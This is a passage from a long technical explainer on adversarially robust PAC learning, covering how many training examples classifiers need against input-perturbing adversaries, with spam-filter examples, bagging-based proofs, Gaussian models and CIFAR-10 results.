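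The remedy is to limit the adversary's precision to some τ > 0. A counterexample z then counts only if the ball of radius τ around z lies within the adversary's reach, and the hypothesis assigns one label to the whole ball while the target assigns it another. For thresholds between 0 and 1 with τ = 0.001, the oracle can force at most eight mistakes. For halfspaces, the perceptron, an online algorithm, makes at most B²/τ² mistakes, where no input the adversary can reach is longer than B. With B = 1 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 10,000 mistakes, and the number of queries is at most on the order of 10,000 times the number of training examples.

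It is realistic to assume that an adversary works with finitely many digits, but this definition also ignores every region of disagreement too thin to contain a ball of radius τ, even if many real inputs lie near it. On bit strings, it removes the problem altogether. With τ = 1, no counterexample to a parity counts, because one flip always changes the label. The same is true of conjunctions with at least one variable, because none outputs 1 on a whole ball of radius 1.

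The first version of the paper, from October 2022, kept the training points away from the target's boundary to avoid a precision limit. An erratum in July 2023 explained why this fails. If the training points are −1 and 1, the boundary is at 0 and the budget is 1.5, the adversary can still cross the boundary and produce infinitely many counterexamples. The corrected theorem requires every input within the adversary's reach to stay away from the boundary. Under that condition, the two definitions of robustness coincide.

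### What could answer such a query?

The paper suggests that a simulated adversary could serve as the oracle. This resembles adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and add the successful attacks to its training data. But under the exact definition, someone must also know the true label of each altered input. The corresponding oracle for the other definition, in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), needs only the label of the original input.

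Confirming that there is no error is even harder than finding one. With 1,000 words and five flips, each training message has about 8.3 trillion altered versions. If people have to label them, they can't check them all, so a search that finds no error doesn't prove that the hypothesis is correct. If the simulated adversary is a fixed, deterministic procedure and the class is finite, the Occam argument still gives a guarantee, but only against that procedure, and a spammer who searches differently may find errors it missed.

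User reports are another source of counterexamples. When spam reaches an inbox and the recipient reports it, the spammer has supplied the altered message and the recipient has supplied its label. Braverman and colleagues have in mind this kind of feedback, where users flag a deployed model's errors and developers update the model. Such reports arrive only after an attack has succeeded, and a lack of reports can mean that no spammer has tried yet.

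An exact oracle is most plausible when the target is a program, because running the program gives the true label of any input. Researchers have used membership and equivalence queries to extract simpler models from recurrent neural networks and to verify binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values. If the target is a large spam classifier and the hypothesis is a small copy of it, a solver could in principle find an altered message on which the two disagree or prove that none exists. If none exists, the copy would be robust in the exact sense, but it would also reproduce any mistakes the large classifier makes on those messages.

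## Does the budget matter if the classifier need only keep its label?

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the number of examples a learner needs doesn't have to grow with the adversary's budget. Montasser, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved this independently in August and September 2026. Their theorems hold for every class of finite VC dimension and every distribution.

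Under this definition, an altered input keeps the label of the original. One labelled training message therefore gives the learner the correct label of every message a spammer could make from it. Under the exact definition, the learner needs an oracle to get that information.

In the realisable case, some function in a finite class C has zero robust risk. A robust empirical risk minimiser picks a function in C with the fewest robust errors on the training set, which here means none. The Occam bound then applies to robust risk, as it did with local equivalence queries, so a training set large enough without an adversary is large enough for every budget.

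For conjunctions of 1,000 words, that is again 13,900 examples, but there is almost nothing to learn in the realisable case. A spammer with one flip can change the label of any message that satisfies the conjunction by deleting a required word. A conjunction can therefore have zero robust risk only if all messages have the same label.

In agnostic learning, no function in the class has to be perfect, and the learner tries to come within ε of the best one. For a finite class, (2/ε²)(ln|C| + ln(2/δ)) examples are enough. With 1,000 words and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 557,000 examples for conjunctions, and this number is again the same for every budget.

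### From the size of the class to its VC dimension

The Occam bound can be loose even for finite classes. For halfspaces on 1,000 bits, it gives about 13.9 million examples in the realisable case, although the VC dimension d of this class is only 1,001. Replacing ln|C| with d is harder to justify in robust learning than in ordinary learning, because the adversary chooses a different altered input for each function.

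Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, dealt with this by giving each function a third possible output, "always wrong", at every input where the adversary can change its answer. They then defined the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of robust errors. If this dimension is D, a robust empirical risk minimiser needs at most on the order of

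(D·log(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples, even in the agnostic case.

For halfspaces on n real-valued features, D is n + 1 under all the usual distance limits, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. For other classes, D can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the VC dimension. The proof for halfspaces assumes that the adversary can add the same convex set of changes to every input. This excludes bit flips, which raise a 0 but lower a 1.

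Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, considered an adversary that chooses among at most k altered versions of each input. Their bound is on the order of d·log k/ε in the realisable case, up to further logarithmic factors.

The log k term comes from counting the altered versions of the m training examples. There are at most mk of them, and by Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label them in at most (emk/d)^d ways, where e ≈ 2.718. On this sample, the class therefore behaves much like a finite class whose size has logarithm d·ln(emk/d).

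On bit strings, k is the number of strings in a ball of radius ρ, so log k is roughly ρ·log n. For 1,000 words and five flips, k is 8.3 trillion and log₂ k is about 43. For ten flips, log₂ k is about 78. The budget still matters in this bound, but the number of examples grows in proportion to it rather than exponentially.

### When the learner has to leave the class

The bounds so far apply to proper learners, which output a function from the class. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that a proper learner sometimes cannot avoid the dependence on k, even when the VC dimension is 1.

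A version of their construction works for a 1,000-word filter and five flips. It uses 51 legitimate messages, far enough apart that no two share an altered version. Each filter wrongly blocks one altered version of each of 17 of these messages and lets everything else through. The class has one filter for each choice of 17 messages, about 15 trillion in all, and no two filters block the same altered message. This is possible because each original has 8.3 trillion altered versions, and only 4.9 trillion filters block a version of it.

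The VC dimension is 1 because no two filters in the class block the same altered message. To label two altered messages in every possible way, the class would need one filter that blocks both and another that blocks only one of them, and those two filters would block the same message.

Suppose the test messages are drawn uniformly from the 34 originals on which the target filter makes no robust errors. After 17 training examples, at least 34 of the 51 originals have not appeared. At least half of those can occur at test time, but the learner cannot tell which from the data. A proper learner must output a filter with 17 faults. Averaged over the possible targets, at least a quarter of its test messages will be vulnerable.

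With ten flips, the same construction works with 90 originals and 30 training examples. On real-valued inputs, each original can have infinitely many altered versions, so the construction works for any number of training examples. Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such classes into one class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any amount of data.

An improper learner can succeed easily here by choosing the function that lets every message through, which is not in the class but has zero robust risk. A majority vote among any three different filters gives this function, because no two filters block the same message.

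Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner gathers all altered versions of the training examples and uses boosting, which adds functions one at a time, each chosen to correct the errors of those before it. The majority vote of these functions labels every altered version correctly. A small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct the vote, and a classifier with such a short description cannot overfit much.

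Up to logarithmic factors, this learner needs d·d*/ε examples. The dual VC dimension, d*, is the largest number of functions in the class for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10. So a bound that did not depend on the budget already existed in 2019, but it could be exponential in d.

### The 2026 bounds

In the realisable case, both 2026 papers reduce the number of examples to

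O((d + log(1/δ))/ε).

This holds for every perturbation map, provided the learner knows the map. A perturbation map assigns to each input the set of altered versions available to the adversary. One map assigns each input the ball of radius ρ around it. Another might let a spammer replace words with synonyms but not delete them.

No bound that covers every map can improve on this one by more than a constant factor, because one possible map gives the adversary no choice. The problem is then ordinary learning, which already needs this many examples in the worst case. A particular class and map can need far fewer. Montasser and colleagues pointed out that if the adversary can turn any input into any other, zero robust risk is possible only when all labels are the same, so one example is enough and the largest possible budget makes learning easier.

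*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* also gives the best possible agnostic rate, O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²). More precisely, if R* is the lowest robust risk in the class, the learner's robust risk is at most

R* + C·(√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. The square root disappears when R* = 0, which leaves the realisable rate. Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of log² m inside the square root and does not improve when R* is small.

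These results concern the worst-case distribution. On a particular kind of data, such as Gaussian clusters, ordinary learning can need far fewer examples than in its worst case, so robust learning may still need more.

### Binomial bagging

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many random parts of the training set and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a version called binomial bagging:

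1. Take every subset of the m training examples, including the empty one.
2. Run a robust empirical risk minimiser on each subset to get a function from the class.
3. Label each new input by a majority vote of these 2^m functions.

With three examples there are eight subsets and eight votes. If a fair coin toss decides whether to keep each example, every subset is equally likely, and the number of examples kept follows a binomial distribution.

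Voting helps because the functions misclassify different inputs. Each may be vulnerable near many test messages, as every filter in the 51-message class is, but an adversary must find one altered message that at least half of them misclassify. Montasser expresses this by changing who picks first. If we pick a function before the adversary picks an altered input, the chance of an error may never approach zero, however much data there is. If the adversary must pick first, only a small share of the functions misclassify the altered input, on average over test inputs.

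### The counting proof

To test the vote on examples it has not seen, we leave out each of the m training examples in turn, run binomial bagging on the others, and check whether the adversary can cause an error on the one left out. Let q be the number of examples for which it can. For each of these, we pick one altered input on which the vote is wrong and call it the witness. We aim to show that q is at most 60d.

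Half of all subsets omit any given example, and the functions from these subsets took part in the vote against it. The vote was wrong at the witness, so at least half of those functions were wrong there. Therefore, at least a quarter of all subsets produce a function that is wrong at this witness.

It follows that, on average over all subsets, a function is wrong at no fewer than q/4 of the q witnesses. Then at least one subset in 16 must produce a function that is wrong at q/5 witnesses or more. If fewer did, the average would be below

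(1/16)·q + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

Next, record for each function which witnesses it gets wrong. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d such patterns when q is at least d. The subsets that produce at least q/5 errors must share these patterns among them, so at least one such pattern comes from a share of at least

1/(16·(eq/d)^d)

of all subsets.

But a subset that contains an example always produces a function that is right at its witness. The robust empirical risk minimiser made no robust errors on the examples it saw, and the witness is an altered version of one of them. A subset with this pattern must therefore omit every example whose witness the function gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of these, and only a share of 2^(−q/5) of all subsets omits that many given examples. Comparing the two shares gives

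2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only like a power of q, so q cannot be large. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that q ≤ 60d.

This calculation does not depend on how many altered inputs are available to the adversary. The proof uses one witness for each example, whether the adversary chose it from 1,001 possibilities or from infinitely many. The earlier argument had to apply Sauer's lemma to all mk altered inputs at once, which introduced log k.

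An example left out of a random sample can serve as a fresh test example, so the average robust risk of binomial bagging with m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. For halfspaces on 1,000 bits, about 1.2 million examples bring this average below 0.05. The Occam bound requires 13.9 million, but it holds with 95 per cent probability rather than on average. For conjunctions, the new bound does not improve on the Occam bound, because ln|C| (693) is smaller than d (1,000).

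To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the learner applies binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. If the vote is wrong on some altered input, at least half of the classifiers are wrong on that input too, so the vote's robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of the classifiers.

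In the agnostic case, a simple majority vote is too crude, so the learner averages each label's share of the votes over different values of t. It then uses a separate third of the data to choose how large the share must be before it outputs 1.

### How many times the learner must call the minimiser

Binomial bagging as described is impractical, because even 100 examples have about 10^30 subsets. A random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote. Montasser draws samples with replacement instead of subsets, and proves that on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to the robust empirical risk minimiser are enough. These calls are independent, so they can run in parallel. The 2019 learner uses boosting, which has to make its calls in sequence, and it needed on the order of m^d of them.

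Montasser also proves that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for a learner that can access the class only through such calls. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many training examples it has. For d = 10, 2,046 calls are too few. By contrast, a majority vote of three functions can reach the optimal sample complexity in ordinary learning.

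The construction uses a very large class, so the target is almost certainly not among the functions the learner receives. If the learner receives at most d* − 1 functions, some pair of inputs has opposite true labels even though each function gives both inputs the same label. A majority vote, or any other rule that uses only the functions' outputs, must then be wrong on one of the two. The construction places the inputs at random, so their positions don't help the learner tell them apart either.

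The bound is much smaller for common classes. Montasser notes that d* equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for many neural networks. Montasser also leaves open whether a learner could do better by using properties of the class.

If an application needs a single function from the class, bagging can still provide one when the class's projection number k_p is finite. This is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for any collection of functions in the class, some function in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a share 1/k_p of them disagree with it. When k_p is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner from O((k_p·d·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε) examples. The infinite class that defeats every proper learner must therefore have an infinite k_p.

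### Why the exponential lower bound still holds

Under the exact definition, the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions grows exponentially with the budget, even on uniform data. The linear bound holds for all distributions, including the uniform one. The two results are consistent because they measure a classifier's errors against different labels.

The table compares two filters under the two definitions. The target is again the rule that marks a message as spam if it contains all 16 words on a list, with uniform data and an adversary budget of eight flips.

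| Filter | Exact-in-the-ball risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0 | about 60% |
| "Always legitimate" | about 60% | about 0.0015% |

A spammer can complete the list starting from about 60 per cent of messages. The target labels the completed message spam, so under the exact definition the filter "always legitimate" misclassifies it. Under the constant definition, the correct label is still "legitimate" because the original message was legitimate, so the target misclassifies the completed message.

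The lower bound used two such rules with separate lists. At least half the time, the two rules agree on all 22,700 training examples. A learner must find out which rule is correct if it has to match the target on altered messages, but not if it only has to keep the original labels, because "always legitimate" is nearly perfect for both rules.

The counting proof needs the function produced from a subset to be right at the witness of each example in that subset. This holds under the constant definition, because an example's training label is also the correct label of its witness. It can fail under the exact definition, where the correct label is the target's output at the witness, which the training set seldom contains. A function can then fit every training example and still be wrong at the witness of an example it has seen. Without this step, the proof doesn't limit how many subsets share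 a pattern with many errors.

The proof would also work for exact-in-the-ball risk if the learner knew the target's output on every input within distance ρ of each training example. The only change would be to replace "the label of the example" with "the target's label of the witness". The average exact-in-the-ball risk would again be at most 60d/m. We also wouldn't need to assume that some function has zero robust risk, because the target always has zero exact-in-the-ball risk.

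Local equivalence queries with a radius equal to the budget provide the labels near the training data. Without these queries, a learner needs exponentially many examples under the exact definition because it must find out those labels from random examples alone.

### Where the budget reappears

The agnostic bound limits only the gap between the learner's error and that of the best function in the class. The best function's error can rise with the budget, but Cullina and colleagues point out that it can never fall, because a stronger adversary can do everything a weaker one can.

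Parities show how abrupt the change can be. When the target is a parity, that parity makes no errors without an adversary. But if the data are uniform and the adversary can flip one bit, no function can have a constant-in-the-ball risk below 1/2. Inputs can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in one fixed bit that the parity uses. They have opposite labels, and the adversary can turn either into the other. A classifier that is safe on one must give both that input's label, so it is wrong on the other. At most half of all inputs can therefore be safe, and a constant function reaches this limit for every budget.

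A learner whose risk is within 0.05 of the best possible may therefore have a risk of 0.55. A constant function does better and needs no data. Under the exact definition, 1,005 examples were enough to learn a parity of 1,000 bits against any adversary.

For majority functions, the achievable robustness declines more gradually as the budget grows. Suppose a message is spam if it contains at least 500 of 999 listed words, and each word appears in half of all messages. We can pair messages just above the threshold with messages just below it, so that the adversary can turn both members of a pair into the same altered message. A classifier must give that altered message a single label, which will be wrong for one of the two originals. However much training data it has, any classifier therefore has a risk of at least 12 per cent when the adversary has five flips, and the minimum rises to almost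 24 per cent with ten.

The budget can also affect computing time, because each call to the robust empirical risk minimiser has to account for every change the adversary could make. This check is easy for a single halfspace and a single message. The worst attack consists of the ρ flips that move the total weight furthest towards the wrong side, and the learner can find them by sorting the possible changes. For a CNF formula and an unlimited budget, checking whether any altered version of a legitimate message would be marked as spam amounts to the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computing. If there is no shortcut, the learner may have to try all k altered versions of each message, which is 8.3 trillion when the adversary can make five flips.

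### Tolerant and probabilistic robustness

Before 2026, one way to get better bounds was to make the comparison easier for the learner. In tolerant robust learning, which Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced, the learner faces an adversary that can move an input by a distance r, but it only has to compete with the best function's risk against an adversary that can move the input by (1 + γ)r, for some γ > 0. If the learner's adversary has five flips and γ = 0.2, the benchmark is the lowest risk against six flips.

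This can be a large concession. For the 999-word majority rule, allowing six flips instead of five raises the target's own risk from about 25 to about 30 per cent.

For inputs with p real-valued features, the best earlier bound in the realisable case had a term proportional to d·p·log(1 + 1/γ), so it grew without limit as the tolerance γ approached zero. Montasser points out that the new bound, of order d/ε, depends on neither p nor γ. The learner no longer needs tolerance to limit the number of examples, although tolerance still allows simpler algorithms whose output is almost a function from the class. Even with tolerance, fully proper learning remains impossible for some classes, again of VC dimension 1.

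Another relaxation weakens the adversary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) devotes a chapter to probabilistic robustness, which aims to balance average and worst-case performance. A classifier is probabilistically robust at an input if it correctly labels most, but not necessarily all, altered versions of that input.

On bit strings, this can be a far weaker requirement. Suppose a legitimate message lacks three of the 16 words on the list. A spammer with five flips can add them deliberately, but five different flips chosen at random from 1,000 would add all three only about six times in 100 million. So a filter using the 16-word rule would count as robust on this message under almost any probabilistic standard, even though a spammer who knows the rule can change the filter's answer every time.

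## Do real-valued data and trained networks show the same growth?

For real-valued inputs, the budget ρ is a distance, and the number of examples needed can grow much more slowly with it than for conjunctions on bit strings, where the lower bound nearly quadrupled with every extra flip. In the best-known real-valued model, the number is roughly proportional to ρ², so doubling the budget roughly quadruples the number. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed this model under the constant-in-the-ball definition.

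### Two Gaussian clouds

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has n real-valued features and equals yθ plus noise, where θ is a vector the learner doesn't know. The Euclidean length of θ is √n, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The noise in each feature is independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. The inputs therefore form two clouds, one around θ for positive labels and one around −θ for negative labels. The adversary can change every feature at once, each by at most ρ (a limit on the ℓ∞ distance).

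A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results, which gives one weight per feature. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the total.

Suppose n = 1,000,000 and σ = 20, so the noise in any one feature is about 20 times the signal. One training example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. On a new positive input, the signal adds about 1,000,000 to the score, because the small contributions from a million features all have the same sign. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 400,000. The average score is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is wrong 0.6 per cent of the time. In general, the signal grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to σ²√n, so one example is enough as long as σ is at most a suitable constant times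 n^(1/4).

If the adversary changes each feature by 1/4 against the sign of its weight, the score falls by a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights. After training on one example, the average absolute weight is about 16, nearly all of it noise, so the attack lowers the score by about 4 million. The classifier, which has 99.4 per cent ordinary accuracy, then fails on practically every input.

Averaging over m examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of √m, so the average score under attack becomes positive once m exceeds about 0.64ρ²σ². Since σ² can be as large as a constant times √n, the number of examples needed is of order ρ²√n.

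### The theorem and its range

Schmidt and colleagues prove the upper bound for σ ≤ n^(1/4)/32. With high probability, averaging has a robust risk of at most 1 per cent if

- m ≥ 1, for ρ ≤ ¼·n^(−1/4);
- m ≥ 64ρ²√n, for ρ between ¼·n^(−1/4) and ¼.

For the lower bound, they draw each entry of θ from a standard normal distribution. Any learner with

m ≤ ρ²σ²/(8 ln n)

examples then has an expected robust risk of at least ½(1 − 1/n), which is almost as bad as guessing. When σ is proportional to n^(1/4), the two bounds differ only by a constant and the factor ln n.

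The proof of the lower bound uses the learner's best estimate of θ from the training examples. If no entry of that estimate exceeds ρ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the estimate from each positive input and add it to each negative one. The two classes then have the same distribution, given everything the learner knows. The logarithm arises because the largest of n normal values is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. The adversary uses the same shift for every input in a class and against every learner, so it doesn't need to know which classifier it is attacking.

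The theorem establishes a growth rate, but its constants are too loose to predict how many examples a particular data set needs. For a million features, the upper bound allows σ up to about 0.99 and gives 4,000 examples for ρ = 1/4, but a direct calculation shows that one example is enough. If σ stays at the largest value the theorem allows, one example remains enough until the input has about 600 million features. For σ = 20, the lower bound is less than one example.

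*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) closed the logarithmic gap for randomly drawn θ by deriving the lowest risk any learner can achieve with a given number of examples. The optimal learner estimates θ, ignores every feature whose estimated mean is below ρ (the adversary can erase it) and reduces the other means by ρ. The table compares this learner with averaging for a million features, σ = 20 and a robust risk of at most 1 per cent.

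| Budget ρ | Examples needed by averaging | Examples needed by the best learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/16 | about 4 | about 4 |
| 1/8 | about 9 | about 7 |
| 1/4 | about 26 | about 14 |
| 1/2 | about 100 | about 37 |

Raising the adversary's budget from 1/4 to 1/2 multiplies the training data needed by about four for averaging and by less than three for the best learner. For conjunctions, raising the budget from 8 to 16 flips multiplies the lower bound by 4^8, or about 65,000.

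The difference comes largely from how much the learner gains from each example. In the Gaussian model, every example slightly improves every weight, whereas a learner of conjunctions gets almost no information about a long rule until its sample contains a rare positive example. The definitions of robustness also differ. The exponential bound that Diochnos and colleagues derived for halfspaces on Gaussian data uses the exact definition.

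### Nearly binary inputs

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every feature is −1 or +1. The two classes have exactly opposite typical patterns, and each feature matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Again, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs on the order of √n examples, up to logarithmic factors, against an adversary who can change every feature by up to ρ, when ρ is near the largest budget the classifier can withstand.

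A slightly different classifier needs only one training example for any ρ below 1. It first rounds each feature to −1 or +1, which undoes every change smaller than 1, and then applies the linear rule learned from that example. An adversary limited to such changes is much weaker than the one who flips bits, because turning −1 into +1 takes a change of 2.

### Room below the worst case

Under the 2026 bounds, the number of examples doesn't depend on the budget, unlike in the Gaussian result. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* attributes the apparent conflict to the Gaussian result being specific to one distribution.

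Both can be true because the distribution-free guarantee is far larger than what the Gaussian data requires. Linear classifiers of this kind have VC dimension n, so with a million features and ε = 0.01 the guarantee is on the order of 100 million examples, whatever the budget. Ordinary learning on the two Gaussian clouds needs one example. An adversary can raise that to 100, which is still a million times smaller than the worst-case figure. Since ρ²√n grows more slowly than n, the Gaussian requirement stays below the worst case as the number of features increases.

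In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues asked whether the number of examples usually needed to learn halfspaces, which is proportional to n, is also enough against a test-time adversary. Cullina and colleagues answered this the same year in their work on the adversarial VC dimension.

### Exponential growth in a sharper bound

Averaging keeps giving weight to features that the adversary can erase, so its risk can stay above the lowest possible risk no matter how much data it gets. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, showed this in a simulation with 50 features and gave an efficient learner whose risk does converge to the lowest possible. Their learner works for any pattern of correlated noise and for many distance limits besides ℓ∞.

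Their main idea is to replace the adversary by an ordinary learning problem in which the two clouds are closer together. Let r be the distance between the centres, measured in units of noise, after the adversary has moved them as close as its budget allows. The lowest possible robust risk is then the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds r/2. With m examples, the best learner's risk exceeds this minimum by about

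e^(−r²/8)·n/m,

up to lower-order factors in r. Ordinary learning follows the same formula with the original distance.

How much a budget reduces r depends on how the signal is spread across the features. Dan and colleagues compare two cases in which each centre is at distance 6 from the origin. In the first, every feature has mean 6/√n. An adversary who can move each feature by 6/√n erases the signal, and no classifier does better than chance. In the second, one feature has mean 6 and the others have mean 0. For large n, the same adversary has little effect, and the lowest possible risk is about one in a billion.

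Under the excess-risk formula, the number of examples needed does grow exponentially with the budget. Suppose the adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ, σ = 1 and each centre is at distance 4 from the origin. To keep the excess risk at a fixed level, a learner then needs about e^(4ρ − ρ²/2) times as many examples as without an adversary, which is 33 times as many for ρ = 1 and 403 times as many for ρ = 2.

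Much of this increase comes from requiring the same absolute accuracy on a harder problem. The lowest possible risk also rises, from 0.003 per cent without an adversary to 0.13 per cent for ρ = 1 and 2.3 per cent for ρ = 2. If the learner only has to come within 10 per cent of the lowest possible risk, the exponential terms cancel and the number of examples changes only by modest factors. This does not explain the growth in the conjunction bound, because the lowest possible risk under the exact definition is always 0.

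### Real images are well separated

Gaussian clouds always overlap, but the classes in image data sets may be far apart. Bhagoji and colleagues measured this separation on 2,000 training images from each of two classes, such as the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST. They matched images of opposite classes that the adversary could turn into the same altered image. As with majority functions, the number of matched pairs gives a lower limit on the risk over those images.

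Under the ℓ∞ distance, the classes were so well separated that the limit was of little interest. Under the Euclidean distance, trained networks did worse than the limit, so overlap between the classes explains only part of their errors. The gap widened as the budget increased, especially on CIFAR-10, and robust training no longer converged beyond a distance of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The calculation gives no sample complexity, because a classifier that separates the training images perfectly may still fail on new ones.

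### When more data makes a classifier worse

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for the Gaussian model, more data can make an adversarially trained classifier worse on unaltered inputs. They limited the size of each weight and used a loss that rewards a large score for the correct label. The robust learner then gives a feature full weight if the absolute value of its average over the training set exceeds ρ, and no weight otherwise.

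Suppose every feature has mean 1, the noise has standard deviation 2 and the budget is 1.5. With four examples, a feature's average lands above 1.5 by chance about 31 per cent of the time, and below −1.5 less than 1 per cent of the time. The classifier therefore gives weight to many features, nearly all with the right sign. With 16 examples only 16 per cent of features get a nonzero weight, and with 100 examples 0.6 per cent do. A budget of 1.5 is enough to erase the whole signal, so robust classification is impossible here, and with unlimited data the classifier ignores every feature.

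When the budget is below the mean, a robust classifier's loss on unaltered inputs eventually approaches that of an ordinary classifier, but the gap can widen first. With mean 1, standard deviation 2 and a budget of 0.99, the gap keeps widening up to at least 36 training examples. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that the effect of more data depends on the adversary's strength. Against a weak adversary, more data always lowers the test loss. Against a medium one, the loss can fall, rise and fall again. Against a strong one, it rises after at most a brief initial drop.

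### Accuracy against training-set size

Schmidt and colleagues also looked for a gap on real image datasets. They trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and attacked each network with several ℓ∞ budgets. For each subset size and test budget, they plotted the best accuracy that any combination of network size and training budget achieved.

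On all three data sets, reaching a given accuracy took significantly more images with an adversary than without one. The gap was clearest on SVHN, the only set large enough for the curves to level off. There, ordinary accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The curves show a gap at each budget but don't establish a law for how it grows.

MNIST images are almost black and white, so the model with features of −1 and +1 suggests that rounding their pixels should help. Schmidt and colleagues fixed the network's first layer to push pixels towards black or white, and the network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

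On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47 per cent of attacked test images correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87 per cent, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. In a related effect called robust overfitting, further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training set but worsens robust performance on new images.

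### Unlabelled and generated images

Robustness in the constant sense mostly requires stable predictions, and a learner can train for stability without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this works in the Gaussian model. If m₀ labelled examples are enough for modest ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy takes about ρ²√(n·m₀) examples, but only m₀ of them need labels. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and then averages the newly labelled examples.

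In the case with a million features, the classifier trained on one example labels new inputs with 99.4 per cent accuracy, so further human labels are almost unnecessary. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that a single labelled example can be enough in this model, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion. But if half of the unlabelled inputs contain no signal, Carmon and colleagues' bound requires twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

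They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images from a larger collection. Ordinary self-training on these images gave 96.4 per cent accuracy without an attack but 0 per cent under attack, so the extra data helped only when combined with robust training. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 percentage points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one more percentage point.

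Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used images from a diffusion model, which generates them by gradually removing noise, and needed no outside data set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of generated images to 300 million. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the adversary can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

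| Training | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without extra data, as tested by Carmon and colleagues | 50,000 real | 55.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 550,000 real, mostly unlabelled | 62.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | up to 50 million generated | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 74% |

From the second row to the last, the number of images rises more than 500-fold and accuracy rises by 11.5 points, or about four points per tenfold increase in images. This overstates the effect of data because the networks and training methods also improved, although the stronger set of attacks used in the last two rows has the opposite effect.

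Progress since then has come from changes in training as well as from more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier so that its internal representations resemble those of a diffusion model. This consistently improves adversarial training beyond what generated images achieve alone.

### What a training curve measures

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 million to 100 million images. For a network with P parameters and m images of a given quality, it is

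loss = A/P^a + B/m^b + L₀,

where the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments and L₀ is the loss that remains however large P and m become. With good generated images, ten times as much computing power is best spent on a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. The budget doesn't appear in the formula because every run used the same one, so the fit cannot show how the need for data grows with ρ.

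Curves that do vary the budget, like those of Schmidt and colleagues, still cannot establish a lower bound on the data needed, because each curve covers only one training method. If a network reaches some robust accuracy with 100,000 images, and no stronger attack lowers it, then 100,000 images are enough for that accuracy. If the network falls short, a better training method might still reach that accuracy with the same images.

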